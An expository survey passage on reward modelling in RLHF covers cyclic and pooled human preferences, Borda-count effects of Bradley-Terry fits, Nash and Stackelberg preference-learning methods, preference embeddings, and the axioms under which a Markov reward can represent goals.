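Engineers rarely choose these proportions on purpose. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out that a reward model depends on the policy that generated its training responses. If that policy often produces A and B, the dataset will contain many comparisons of A and B.

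### Consistent people who form a cycle

Pooled preference data can contain a cycle even when no annotator has cyclic preferences. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A, so each preference in the cycle has a two-thirds majority. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

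Pásztor and colleagues note that these three rankings produce a cycle whenever each group makes up less than half the population, so the groups don't have to be equal in size. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, for example, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that even with three annotators, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The proof concerns whether there is any cycle at all, so it doesn't show that cycles are common. If three people rank three responses at random, a cycle appears 5.6% of the time. A hundred responses contain 161,700 sets of three, so at least one cycle is nearly inevitable even though most sets have none. Real annotators also agree more than random rankings would.

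### Most wins instead of most votes

Pooling causes trouble even without a cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, so it wins every majority vote it takes part in. The Bradley-Terry fit puts B first:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
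| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when it really loses 60% of the time.

The reason lies in how fitting works. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when each response's predicted wins match its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b)$$

A response with a higher score has better predicted odds against every rival, so it has more predicted wins in total and must therefore have more actual wins too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves in general that the fitted scores rank responses by their average rate of winning, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count.

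B's unanimous victory over C outweighs its narrow defeat by A. If annotators had never seen C, the fit would put A ahead of B by 0.41. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, changes which of the other two responses the policy learns to produce.

One can defend this result because 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. If each step in a person's ranking is worth 1 point, B averages 1.4 and A averages 1.2. But the comparisons don't show how large the steps are. If the majority value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the minority's steps stay at 1 point, A averages 6 and B still averages 1.4. Both cases produce the same votes, and therefore the same fitted scores.

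Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises high-school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but harms the students who need the money. If people could score responses on a common scale, fitting those scores by least squares would recover the average benefit, but comparisons record only which response each person prefers.

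The Borda count also rewards strategic answers. In the example with A, B and C, people in the majority can make their favourite, A, win by pretending to prefer C to B. If more than a third of them do this, B's average falls below 60% and A ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who understand the system have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

They use the term hidden context for anything that influences an answer but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, some annotators picked the more helpful and honest response, while others picked the response that refused a harmful request. A reward model trained on both sets combines the two standards by counting how often each response wins, although nobody decided that it should.

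Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. When they trained such a model on the Anthropic data, it gave wide ranges to responses on which the two standards conflicted. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, exploit that conflict. Penalising responses with a wide range made the model much less likely to favour jailbroken answers.

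Options whose scores vary can even form a mild cycle. Suppose A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, with each number equally likely and each draw independent. All three average 5, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

### Whether individuals have cycles

Cycles in pooled preferences can arise from the arithmetic of combining people's judgements. Whether individuals have cyclic preferences is an empirical question that psychologists have debated for more than fifty years.

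The classic evidence for cyclic preferences comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered students pairs of gambles from a series of five. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The chances were shown as shaded sectors on discs, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to win. People tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the safer gamble when comparing the first and last, where the difference in chances was obvious. Someone who does this prefers the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first.

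From a group of eighteen students, Tversky selected eight who had shown signs of the pattern in a preliminary session. He tested them repeatedly, and most of them showed it. The experiment therefore shows that such cycles can occur, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), and challenged the interpretation. They argue that a cycle in how often someone chooses each option doesn't prove that the person ever held a cyclic preference. The person might have a consistent ranking each time but a different one from day to day, just as the three groups of annotators have different rankings.

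Researchers can test this explanation because a consistent ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". In any mixture of consistent rankings, the percentages of rankings that satisfy each statement can therefore add up to at most 200%. For example, all three percentages could be two-thirds, but they could not all be 75%. Regenwetter and colleagues found that the data from many studies designed to produce cycles stay within such limits.

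Their reply weakens the case that people are inconsistent, but a person whose rankings vary can still produce choice frequencies that no single score fits. If the rankings vary with the person's state of mind, an engineer could in principle learn a separate reward for each state.

A third possibility is that one person applies several standards. An annotator might pick whichever reply is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and warmth. If three replies rank A, B, C from best to worst on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity and C, A, B on warmth, the annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a genuine cycle, and it arises for the same reason that one can arise in a population.

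Cyclic preferences are hard to find in standard training data. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses at once, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. In many other datasets each response appears in only one comparison, so the data can't reveal one either. Pásztor and colleagues cite earlier work that observed cycles in human preference data, but a useful estimate of how often annotators' preferences are cyclic would require the same people to judge all three pairs of a set of three responses more than once.

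Repetition matters because random errors also produce cycles. A person who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, produces a cycle 12.7% of the time when judging each pair once. These cycles are equally likely to run in either direction, as the model requires for any set of scores. Someone with the two-in-three cycle would produce a cycle in one direction 30% of the time and in the other only 4%. Evidence against a single score therefore comes from an excess of cycles in one direction, not from the overall rate of cycles.

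*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) measured how often language models produce cycles when they judge answers to questions that need long explanations. The models' judgements violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. A judge that tossed a coin would produce a cycle in 25% of all sets of three answers, and in a larger share under this study's count, which leaves out sets where one answer wins the first two comparisons. The models' rates matter for systems trained on AI judgements. Although the dataset contains 1.3 million human comparisons, these rates are not estimates of how often people have cyclic preferences.

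### A game between policies

Munos and colleagues avoid the single score by training a preference model, which takes two responses to the same prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This model can represent any pattern of pairwise choices, including a cycle. Its output doesn't depend directly on how often each pair appears in the data, although it still needs enough examples to learn from.

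Without a score, however, engineers need another definition of the best policy. Munos and colleagues imagine two policies that each answer the same prompt, with a person choosing the winner:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The best policy is the one that does best against the opponent most likely to beat it. It wins at least half the time against every rival, so two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits this formulation to an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues. Munos and colleagues added the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model.

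In the two-in-three cycle, a policy that always answers A loses to C two-thirds of the time, and always answering B or C has the same weakness. A policy that picks each response a third of the time can't be beaten. Against an opponent who always answers A, for example, it wins 50% of the time when it picks A, 33% when it picks B and 67% when it picks C, which averages to 50%. When 60% rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A, the solution is to always answer A, the majority's first choice.

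Munos and colleagues argue that the mixed Nash solution reflects a divided population better than RLHF does. If the three groups in the Condorcet paradox have shares of 34%, 33% and 33%, A has the highest fitted reward by a tiny margin, and a policy that maximises reward without a penalty always answers A. If one person in a hundred moved from the first group to the second, that policy would always answer B, while the Nash solution would barely change.

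The drift penalty reduces this contrast. A's lead in fitted reward is only about 0.013. If the starting model produces the three responses equally often and the penalty has strength 1, RLHF also gives each response about a third of the time. At strength 0.01, it gives A about 75% of the time.

How much a lottery helps is also debatable. In the evenly divided population, each response is the first choice of a third of people, the second choice of another third and the last choice of the rest. Mixing the responses leaves those proportions unchanged, but no group always gets its worst answer. However, the same user may get different answers to the same question, which Pásztor and colleagues consider undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical.

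Nash learning also counts wins regardless of their size, which can change the result even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy always gives a response worth 3, while another gives a response worth 10 40% of the time and one worth 0 otherwise. The second has the higher expected reward, at 4, but people prefer the first policy's response 57% of the time. Munos and colleagues treat this kind of disagreement as a fault of maximising reward. For a medical assistant, the opposite complaint seems at least as serious, because a policy that gives slightly neater answers 99% of the time and a dangerous one otherwise could win nearly every comparison.

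Training still uses a numerical reward. At each step, the policy and an opponent each write a response, and the policy's reward is the estimated probability that people prefer its response. The opponent is a blend of the current and starting policies in one version of the method, and approximates an average of past policies in another. The choice of opponent matters because a policy that only learns to beat its latest version could cycle forever, replacing A with C, C with B and B with A.

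*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simple self-play, in which the policy competes with itself, may be unstable. It proposes embedding self-play in a series of easier games, each of which discourages the policy from moving far from the solution to the previous game. Pásztor and colleagues likewise argue that learning against a moving opponent can hinder convergence.

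Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarisation against an RLHF baseline. A large language model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries, so the experiment measures how well the policies did by another model's judgements.

### Giving each response a direction

A preference model that reads two responses at a time is expensive when there are many of them. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reduce this cost in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) by processing each response once and representing it as a list of numbers, called a preference embedding. A simple formula then compares any two lists. With two numbers per response, the log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

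$$s_{ij} = v_{i1}v_{j2} - v_{i2}v_{j1}$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If every response has the form $(r, 1)$, the formula reduces to $r_i - r_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. But the pairs of numbers can also be arrows that point in different directions. If the arrows for A, B and C have equal length and are evenly spaced around a circle, each response beats the next by the same amount. A length of 0.89 gives the two-in-three cycle.

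Zhang and colleagues tested this on four artificial datasets whose labels cycle through qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Their model reached 100% accuracy on all four, while Bradley-Terry models scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. No scoring rule can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 62.9% is close to the maximum of 66.7%, although the team likens the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing. The team also reports better results than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and on a chat benchmark after training a policy. Those gains are more relevant to practice than the results on artificial cycles, although a more flexible model may do better for reasons unrelated to cycles.

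Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that preference embeddings can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and a fourth response, D, beats them all. On a circle, an arrow beats only the arrows less than half a turn ahead of it, so D's arrow can't beat the other three, which surround it. Longer lists of numbers can represent a response like D in more cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length there is some cycle for which they can't.

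They therefore add an ordinary score to the embedding. The score represents the overall ranking, and the embedding represents the rest. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, the log-odds are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. These split into scores of 0.33 for A, −0.15 for C and −0.18 for B, plus a purely cyclic advantage of 0.88 for A over B, B over C and C over A. A response such as D can have a high score.

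The combined model adds one number per response. On RewardBench 2, it improved on both Bradley-Terry and plain embeddings, with a gain of 1.23% for one small language model. Huang and colleagues then trained policies by starting with the score and gradually adding the cyclic part. With the small model as the judge, their best policy won 44.75% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, and 46.8% on Arena-Hard. They report that policies trained on the older preference models did significantly worse, though AI judges again decided the results.

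### Answering a draft

Pásztor and colleagues use a Stackelberg game, in which the players move in turn. A Leader writes a response, then a Follower sees it and tries to write one that people would prefer. The Leader learns to write responses that are hard to improve on. Without penalties, the game always has a solution that doesn't involve a lottery.

When the three groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, the Leader chooses A because it has the best worst-case result. A gets 40% of the vote against C, whereas B gets only 35% against A, and C only 25% against B. The Follower answers A with C and, if given C as the next draft, produces B. These three responses include everyone's favourite. Three independent draws from a lottery that gives each response a third of the time would include a given person's favourite only 70% of the time.

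This suits a chatbot that is trained on data from many people but serves one user, who can ask for another answer. In experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, the Follower consistently outperformed RLHF and Nash baselines and improved answers from models it hadn't trained with. The Leader did about as well as the Nash policy. Because the Follower revises a draft, its answer takes more computation than a single response, and some of its advantage may come from having that draft.

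*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) also uses drafts, but without a game. Its method repeatedly replaces the current response with another. The probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to the product of the starting model's probability of producing it and the exponential of how strongly people prefer it to the current response. Repeating this leads to a stable mixture of responses. In the evenly divided cycle, if the starting model gives the three responses equal probability, each again makes up a third of the mixture.

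### When a single score is enough

Cycles may be too rare or too weak to justify using any of these methods in practice. Koriyama and Liang's mathematical results give this objection some support. They measure how far pairwise preferences depart from a difference of scores. When the departure is small, both their method and Nash learning give the RLHF policy plus the same small correction. The reward used for that RLHF policy is each response's average advantage over the starting model's responses. One round of either method recovers the RLHF policy, and the second adds nearly all of the correction. So if cycles are weak, most of what these methods add to RLHF makes little difference.

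Single scores also remain competitive in practice. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models with only the Bradley-Terry objective, using 26 million comparisons that people and language models had checked. One model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model they list, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. They attribute the improvement to both the quality and the quantity of the data. They also found that changing the loss function hadn't helped in one family of older reward models, but caution that this may not hold elsewhere.

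These are the developers' own results. They show that better data can greatly improve a single score, but they don't show that cycles are rare. A benchmark made of separate pairs can't reveal a cycle, because detecting one requires comparing A with B, B with C and C with A.

Xiao and colleagues try to explain why RLHF works well even though it can ignore majorities. They argue that most pairs of responses get only one judgement, so every recorded win counts the same, and a response can no longer make up for a narrow loss to one rival by beating another by a wide margin. They prove that if one response beats every other in the recorded labels, ordinary RLHF gives it the highest score.

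When several people judge each pair, engineers can get the same effect by keeping only the majority's choice. In the example where 60% rank A, B, C, the labels become A over B, A over C and B over C. A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first. The Copeland rule ranks responses this way, by the number of opponents each one defeats.

The guarantee for single labels applies to the recorded labels, which can differ from the majority view. If a different random annotator judges each pair in this example, A wins both of its comparisons in only 36% of datasets, B wins both in 40%, and the remaining 24% contain a cycle. Taking a majority among many annotators avoids this, but it costs more and discards information about how close each vote was.

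The proof also treats each response as having its own score, whereas real reward models share their weights across responses. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study models that score each response with a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that the Bradley-Terry fit for these models can violate majority preferences even when annotators compare every pair equally often and the model can represent the majority's ranking.

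The model can even score a response below one that everyone likes less. In a version of their example, responses have two features. Three-quarters of people like both features, the second three times as much as the first. The others dislike the first feature and don't care about the second. Response D has slightly less of the first feature than response C, and it has more of the second by half that difference. The larger group prefers D for having more of the second feature, and the smaller group prefers it for having less of the first. But most of the training comparisons involve large differences between other responses. To fit them, the model gives the first feature a weight of about 0.76 and the second almost none, so it scores C above D.

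Ge and colleagues design a different rule that respects both majorities and unanimous preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* mentions a later proof that reweighting the usual loss can do the same.

A larger set of features would let the model score C and D separately, but it can also expose disagreements that a simpler model hides. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits the extra loss of a reward model into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from forcing pooled preferences into a single score. As the representation becomes more detailed, the first part shrinks and the second tends to grow.

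The paper measures both parts on people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. Each person's choices are derived from their own ratings or ranking, so they are always consistent, and any cycle must come from pooling. As the representations became more detailed, the first part fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

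## When preferences can be represented by a reward function

A person whose preferences contain no cycles can rank every option, but a reward function may still not represent those preferences. Reinforcement learning adds rewards up over time and averages them over possible outcomes, and a ranking alone doesn't determine those sums and averages. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step.

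The hypothesis is true but nearly trivial if it only requires the desired policy to be the best one under some reward function. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect maximiser, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation meets that requirement, even a delivery robot's policy of driving into the nearest wall. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore sets a harder test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because training on a complex task rarely finds the best one.

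### From order to amount

Choices between sure outcomes show only how a person ranks them. Suppose a traveller ranks a central hotel first, a suburban hotel with a one-dollar refund second, and the same suburban hotel without the refund third. Any three scores that decrease in that order fit this ranking.

Choices between gambles show how much more the traveller prefers one option to another. The traveller could choose between the suburban hotel with the dollar and a ticket that gives the central hotel with probability $p$ and otherwise the suburban hotel without the dollar. They will take the ticket if $p$ is near 1 and the dollar if $p$ is near 0. Someone who would pay fifty dollars for the upgrade should be indifferent at about 2%, so if the suburban hotel scores 0 and the central one scores 1, the dollar is worth about 0.02. The Bradley-Terry model, which infers scores from how reliably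 the same traveller takes the dollar, gave the dollar more than three times the value of the better hotel.

Gambles can also be used to compare two differences in utility. If someone prefers A to B by as much as they prefer C to D, then $u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D)$, which rearranges to $u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C)$. They should therefore be indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and one for B or C. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses this to state conditions on rewards entirely in terms of preferences.

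### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this procedure gives consistent numbers. Their theorem has four axioms. The notation $pA + (1-p)C$ means a lottery that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them, as when they like an apple and a banana equally. It rules out having no view on whether a nurse's career is better than a musician's, although some philosophers think that many options are incomparable in this way.

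Transitivity means that someone who likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, also likes the apple at least as much as the chocolate.

Independence means that a person who prefers A to B also prefers $pA + (1-p)C$ to $pB + (1-p)C$, for any C and any $p$ above 0. Suppose two coins have the same nonzero chance of landing heads. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should choose the apple coin, however likely heads is.

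Many people violate independence in the Allais paradox. When offered either $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, they take the certain $1 million. When offered either an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, they take the 10% chance of $5 million. Both times, they are choosing whether to exchange an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The two choices differ only in whether the other 89% brings $1 million or nothing, and under independence this difference cannot affect which option they prefer.

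Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a free coffee, B no coffee and C death. Someone who wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, for a coffee violates continuity. People who cross a busy road to reach a café evidently accept some risk of death.

A person satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that they prefer whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The zero and unit of $u$ are arbitrary, so $u$ and $au + b$ represent the same preferences for any positive $a$.

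The hotel example shows roughly why. Continuity guarantees a break-even ticket for every outcome between the best and the worst, and independence lets us replace the outcome with that ticket in any lottery. A coin toss between the central hotel and the suburban hotel with a dollar becomes a ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.02 = 51% chance of the central hotel. Every lottery can be reduced this way to a chance of the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and a higher chance is better.

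The axioms allow people to dislike risk. Skalse and Abate expect most people to prefer a guaranteed $900,000 to a 50% chance of $2 million. This preference fits the theorem if the second million adds less utility than the first.

### From whole histories to single steps

In reinforcement learning, an outcome is a whole history, meaning everything the system observed and did. The four axioms give each history $h$ a utility. Bowling and colleagues point out that a reward function then follows trivially. When a new step $t$ extends the history, let its reward be the change in utility:

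$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, because the terms in between cancel. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Christiano and colleagues' reward network, like most reward functions in the field, used only the latest observation and action. This is called a Markov reward, and it requires a fifth condition.

Bowling and colleagues call it temporal indifference. For any step $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two histories or lotteries over histories A and B, the person is indifferent between these two mixtures:

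$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

If $\gamma(t)$ is 1, both mixtures are coin tosses. Suppose a coin decides whether someone spends the afternoon at the beach or at the dentist, and one of the two comes after an hour's wait. Temporal indifference means they don't mind whether the wait comes before the beach or the dentist.

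In terms of utility, the condition is $u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)[u(A) - u(B)]$. Putting the same step in front of two histories shrinks the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Rearranging gives

$$u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A) = u(t \cdot B) - \gamma(t)u(B)$$

The left side involves only A and the right side only B, so this quantity must be the same for every history. Call it $r(t)$. Then, for any history $h$,

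$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

By the Markov reward theorem, preferences satisfy all five conditions exactly when the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The theorem covers both a system's own goals and a designer's goals for it.

### Why one discount factor is too few

The discount in the theorem can differ from step to step, but most systems use a constant one. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a constant is too restrictive, using the example of someone who walks along a cliff forever. The cliff has three parallel paths at different heights, and the walker can jump down a level but never climb back. The table gives Pitis's utilities for staying on each path, followed by illustrative ones for walks that include jumps.

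| Walk | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |
| High path forever | 50 |
| Middle path, jump at once | 80 |
| Middle path, wait one step, then jump | 70 |
| High path, jump twice at once | 70 |
| High path, wait one step, then jump twice | 60 |

Suppose the discount factor is always 0.9. Waiting a step on the middle path lowers the utility from 80 to 70, so the reward for that step must satisfy $r + 0.9 \times 80 = 70$, which gives −2. Staying on the middle path forever repeats the step and totals −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. The same calculation for the high path gives a reward of −3 and a total of −30. The middle path comes out 10 ahead of the high path, though the walker prefers the high path by 50. Changing the constant doesn't help, because the calculated gap is

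$$\frac{70 - 80\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{60 - 70\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 10$$

for every $\gamma$ below 1. Different discounts for the two paths solve the problem. A step on the middle path can have a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and a step on the high path a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5.

Pitis derives variable discount factors from seven axioms. Four are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The other three are that people ignore what a policy would do in situations that never arise, that the plan they prefer before a step is still the one they prefer after it, and that the distant future eventually stops mattering. These axioms allow a discount factor above 1 at some steps, as long as rewards are discounted in the long run.

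Pitis proves that, for any constant discount below 1, some reward function makes the most preferred policy optimal and gives it the right value. That reward function can still rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, as in the cliff example.

### Seeing both sights

Some reasonable goals can't be represented by a reward function with any discount. Suppose a tourist wants to see both a museum and a castle. Seeing both is worth 1, and seeing only one is worth 0, even if the tourist visits it twice. The tourist's preferences satisfy the first four axioms, since every trip has a utility.

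Let the museum have a reward of $m$ and the castle a reward of $c$, and consider trips with two stops and a constant discount:

| Trip | Utility | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Museum, castle | 1 | $m + \gamma c$ |
| Castle, museum | 1 | $c + \gamma m$ |
| Museum, museum | 0 | $m + \gamma m$ |
| Castle, castle | 0 | $c + \gamma c$ |

The first two sums add up to $(1+\gamma)(m+c)$, and so do the last two, so the two good trips can't both score higher than the two bad ones. Variable discounts don't help either. Seeing only the castle and seeing nothing are both worth 0, so the gap between them is 0. Adding a museum visit before each makes the gap 1, but 0 multiplied by any discount is still 0.

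Fitting the usual model to such preferences produces no warning that the model cannot represent them. If annotators compare all four trips equally often, the museum and the castle get equal rewards, and every trip gets the same total. A travel assistant trained on those rewards gets no extra reward for visiting both.

Adding memory to the state fixes this problem. If the state records which sights the tourist has seen, a reward of 1 for completing the pair gives every trip the right value. But the added memory multiplies the number of states. Ten sights can be seen or unseen in 1,024 combinations, and twenty in over a million. If the order of visits matters too, ten sights produce nearly ten million possible records. Bowling and colleagues note that, in general, the reward may depend on the complete history, so a system with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Someone also has to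 decide what the state should record, and that depends on the preferences engineers are trying to learn.

A reward model that scores a whole chatbot response at once needs no extra memory of what came earlier in that response. The problem returns when engineers add up separate scores for successive replies, because the value of one reply can depend on another. For example, a user may need both a diagnosis of a software fault and a fix, and have little use for either alone.

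### Tasks that a Markov reward can't express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who knows what she wants and must convey it to a learning system through rewards. She might specify a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length. A ranking of histories might place reaching a goal safely in under thirty steps above reaching a nearer one in under twenty. The paper proves that each of these three types of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

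One such task is to move around a grid always in the same direction, when the state records only the current square. The acceptable policies are to go always left, always right, always up or always down. If all four are optimal, every direction is optimal on every square, so a policy that changes direction from square to square is also optimal. A similar problem arises for a chatbot that may use British or American spelling but must be consistent. If each word gets the same reward in either spelling, a text that mixes the two gets the same reward as a consistent one.

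Bowling and colleagues trace failures of this kind to temporal indifference. Whether the agent should move left depends on the direction it moved before. Adding that previous direction to the state solves the problem, because the designer can then penalise every change of direction.

Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples is less troubling. In it, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in what it does in a state neither policy reaches. No reward function can give the two policies different values, but Bowling and colleagues reject the demand that one should, because both policies lead to the same histories.

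To find out whether inexpressible tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward tended to fall as the acceptable policies became less alike, though the researchers warn that such trends may not hold in other environments. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only had to beat all the others and didn't have to be equally good.

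An efficient method can find a suitable reward or show that none exists, but it requires a full description of the environment. This requirement matters because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

### Several goals, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate prove that when there are several goals, each with its own reward, a single Markov reward can reproduce the desired order of policies only if that order comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. Suppose an aid programme can deliver 4 units to one village and 0 to another, 0 and 4, or 2 to each. The even split is best if the options are judged by how the worse-off village fares. But any weighted sum scores the even split halfway between the other two options, so the even split can never beat both. A single Markov reward also cannot capture strict priorities or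 minimum thresholds, except in trivial cases.

Some of these goals violate the original axioms, so adding memory isn't enough to let a reward function represent them. Consider a delivery firm that wants as many deliveries as possible while keeping the average risk of an accident at or below 10%. A fast plan makes 10 deliveries with a 15% risk, and a careful plan makes 5 with no risk. The firm prefers the careful plan because the fast one exceeds its limit. But a coin toss between the plans gives an average of 7.5 deliveries at a 7.5% risk, so the firm prefers the toss to the careful plan. This violates the independence axiom, which requires anyone who prefers the careful plan to the fast one to also prefer the careful plan to a coin toss between the two.

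The second class involves risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a reliable total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble averages 5.5. They prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, any Markov reward that ranks all conceivable histories in the same order as the original can change only the scale and the zero point of the totals, so it can't represent this caution by giving less weight to large totals. For example, if there is no discounting and a total of 1 is worth 1 but a total of 2 is worth only 1.4, a step that brings one unit must have a reward of 1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second. A Markov reward gives the same step the same reward whenever it occurs. Like the tourist's problem, this one disappears if the state records the running total.

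The theorem covers every conceivable history, including ones that a particular environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a suitable reward can exist if fewer histories are possible, but designing it takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may fail in other environments.

Their third class is modal tasks, which depend on what a system could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be told that it should always be able to return to its starting point. It never has to go back, but it mustn't do anything that makes going back impossible. In any one known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. No single ordinary reward works in every environment, because a bridge that is the only way back in one may be one of several in another.

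Skalse and Abate argue that listing states by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unknown environments. But this result concerns rewards that don't depend on how the environment works, and a single number per step is still enough when they do. Skalse and Abate sketch, but did not test, a training method in which the system estimates what it could achieve from each state and calculates its reward from those estimates.

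### Why anyone should obey the axioms

People often violate these conditions. Many choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, and some may have cyclic preferences, though psychologists dispute the evidence. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is distinct from their behaviour, so people who act irrationally may still have rational goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) warn that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to meet all five conditions, and should ask whether the goal ought to meet them.

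The best-known argument that preferences should meet such conditions is the money pump. Suppose Dana prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by more than a dollar. She owns A and has 100 dollars. A trader offers her C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. She accepts each time because the swap is worth more than a dollar to her. She now owns A again but has only 97 dollars. After 33 rounds she has one dollar left. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a version in which only the last swap costs anything, and defends each of the four axioms with arguments of this kind.

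Dana might escape by looking ahead. If she knows there will be exactly three offers, she can see that once she holds B, she will pay to get A back. Accepting B therefore means ending up with A, and she prefers C to A, so she stops at C. She has paid one dollar to trade A for C, which was worth more than a dollar to her.

A different sequence of offers catches her even with perfect foresight. She owns A, and the trader announces three offers in advance, the first of which she accepts will end the dealing:

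1. pay a dollar to keep A;
2. swap A for B at no cost;
3. swap A for C at no cost.

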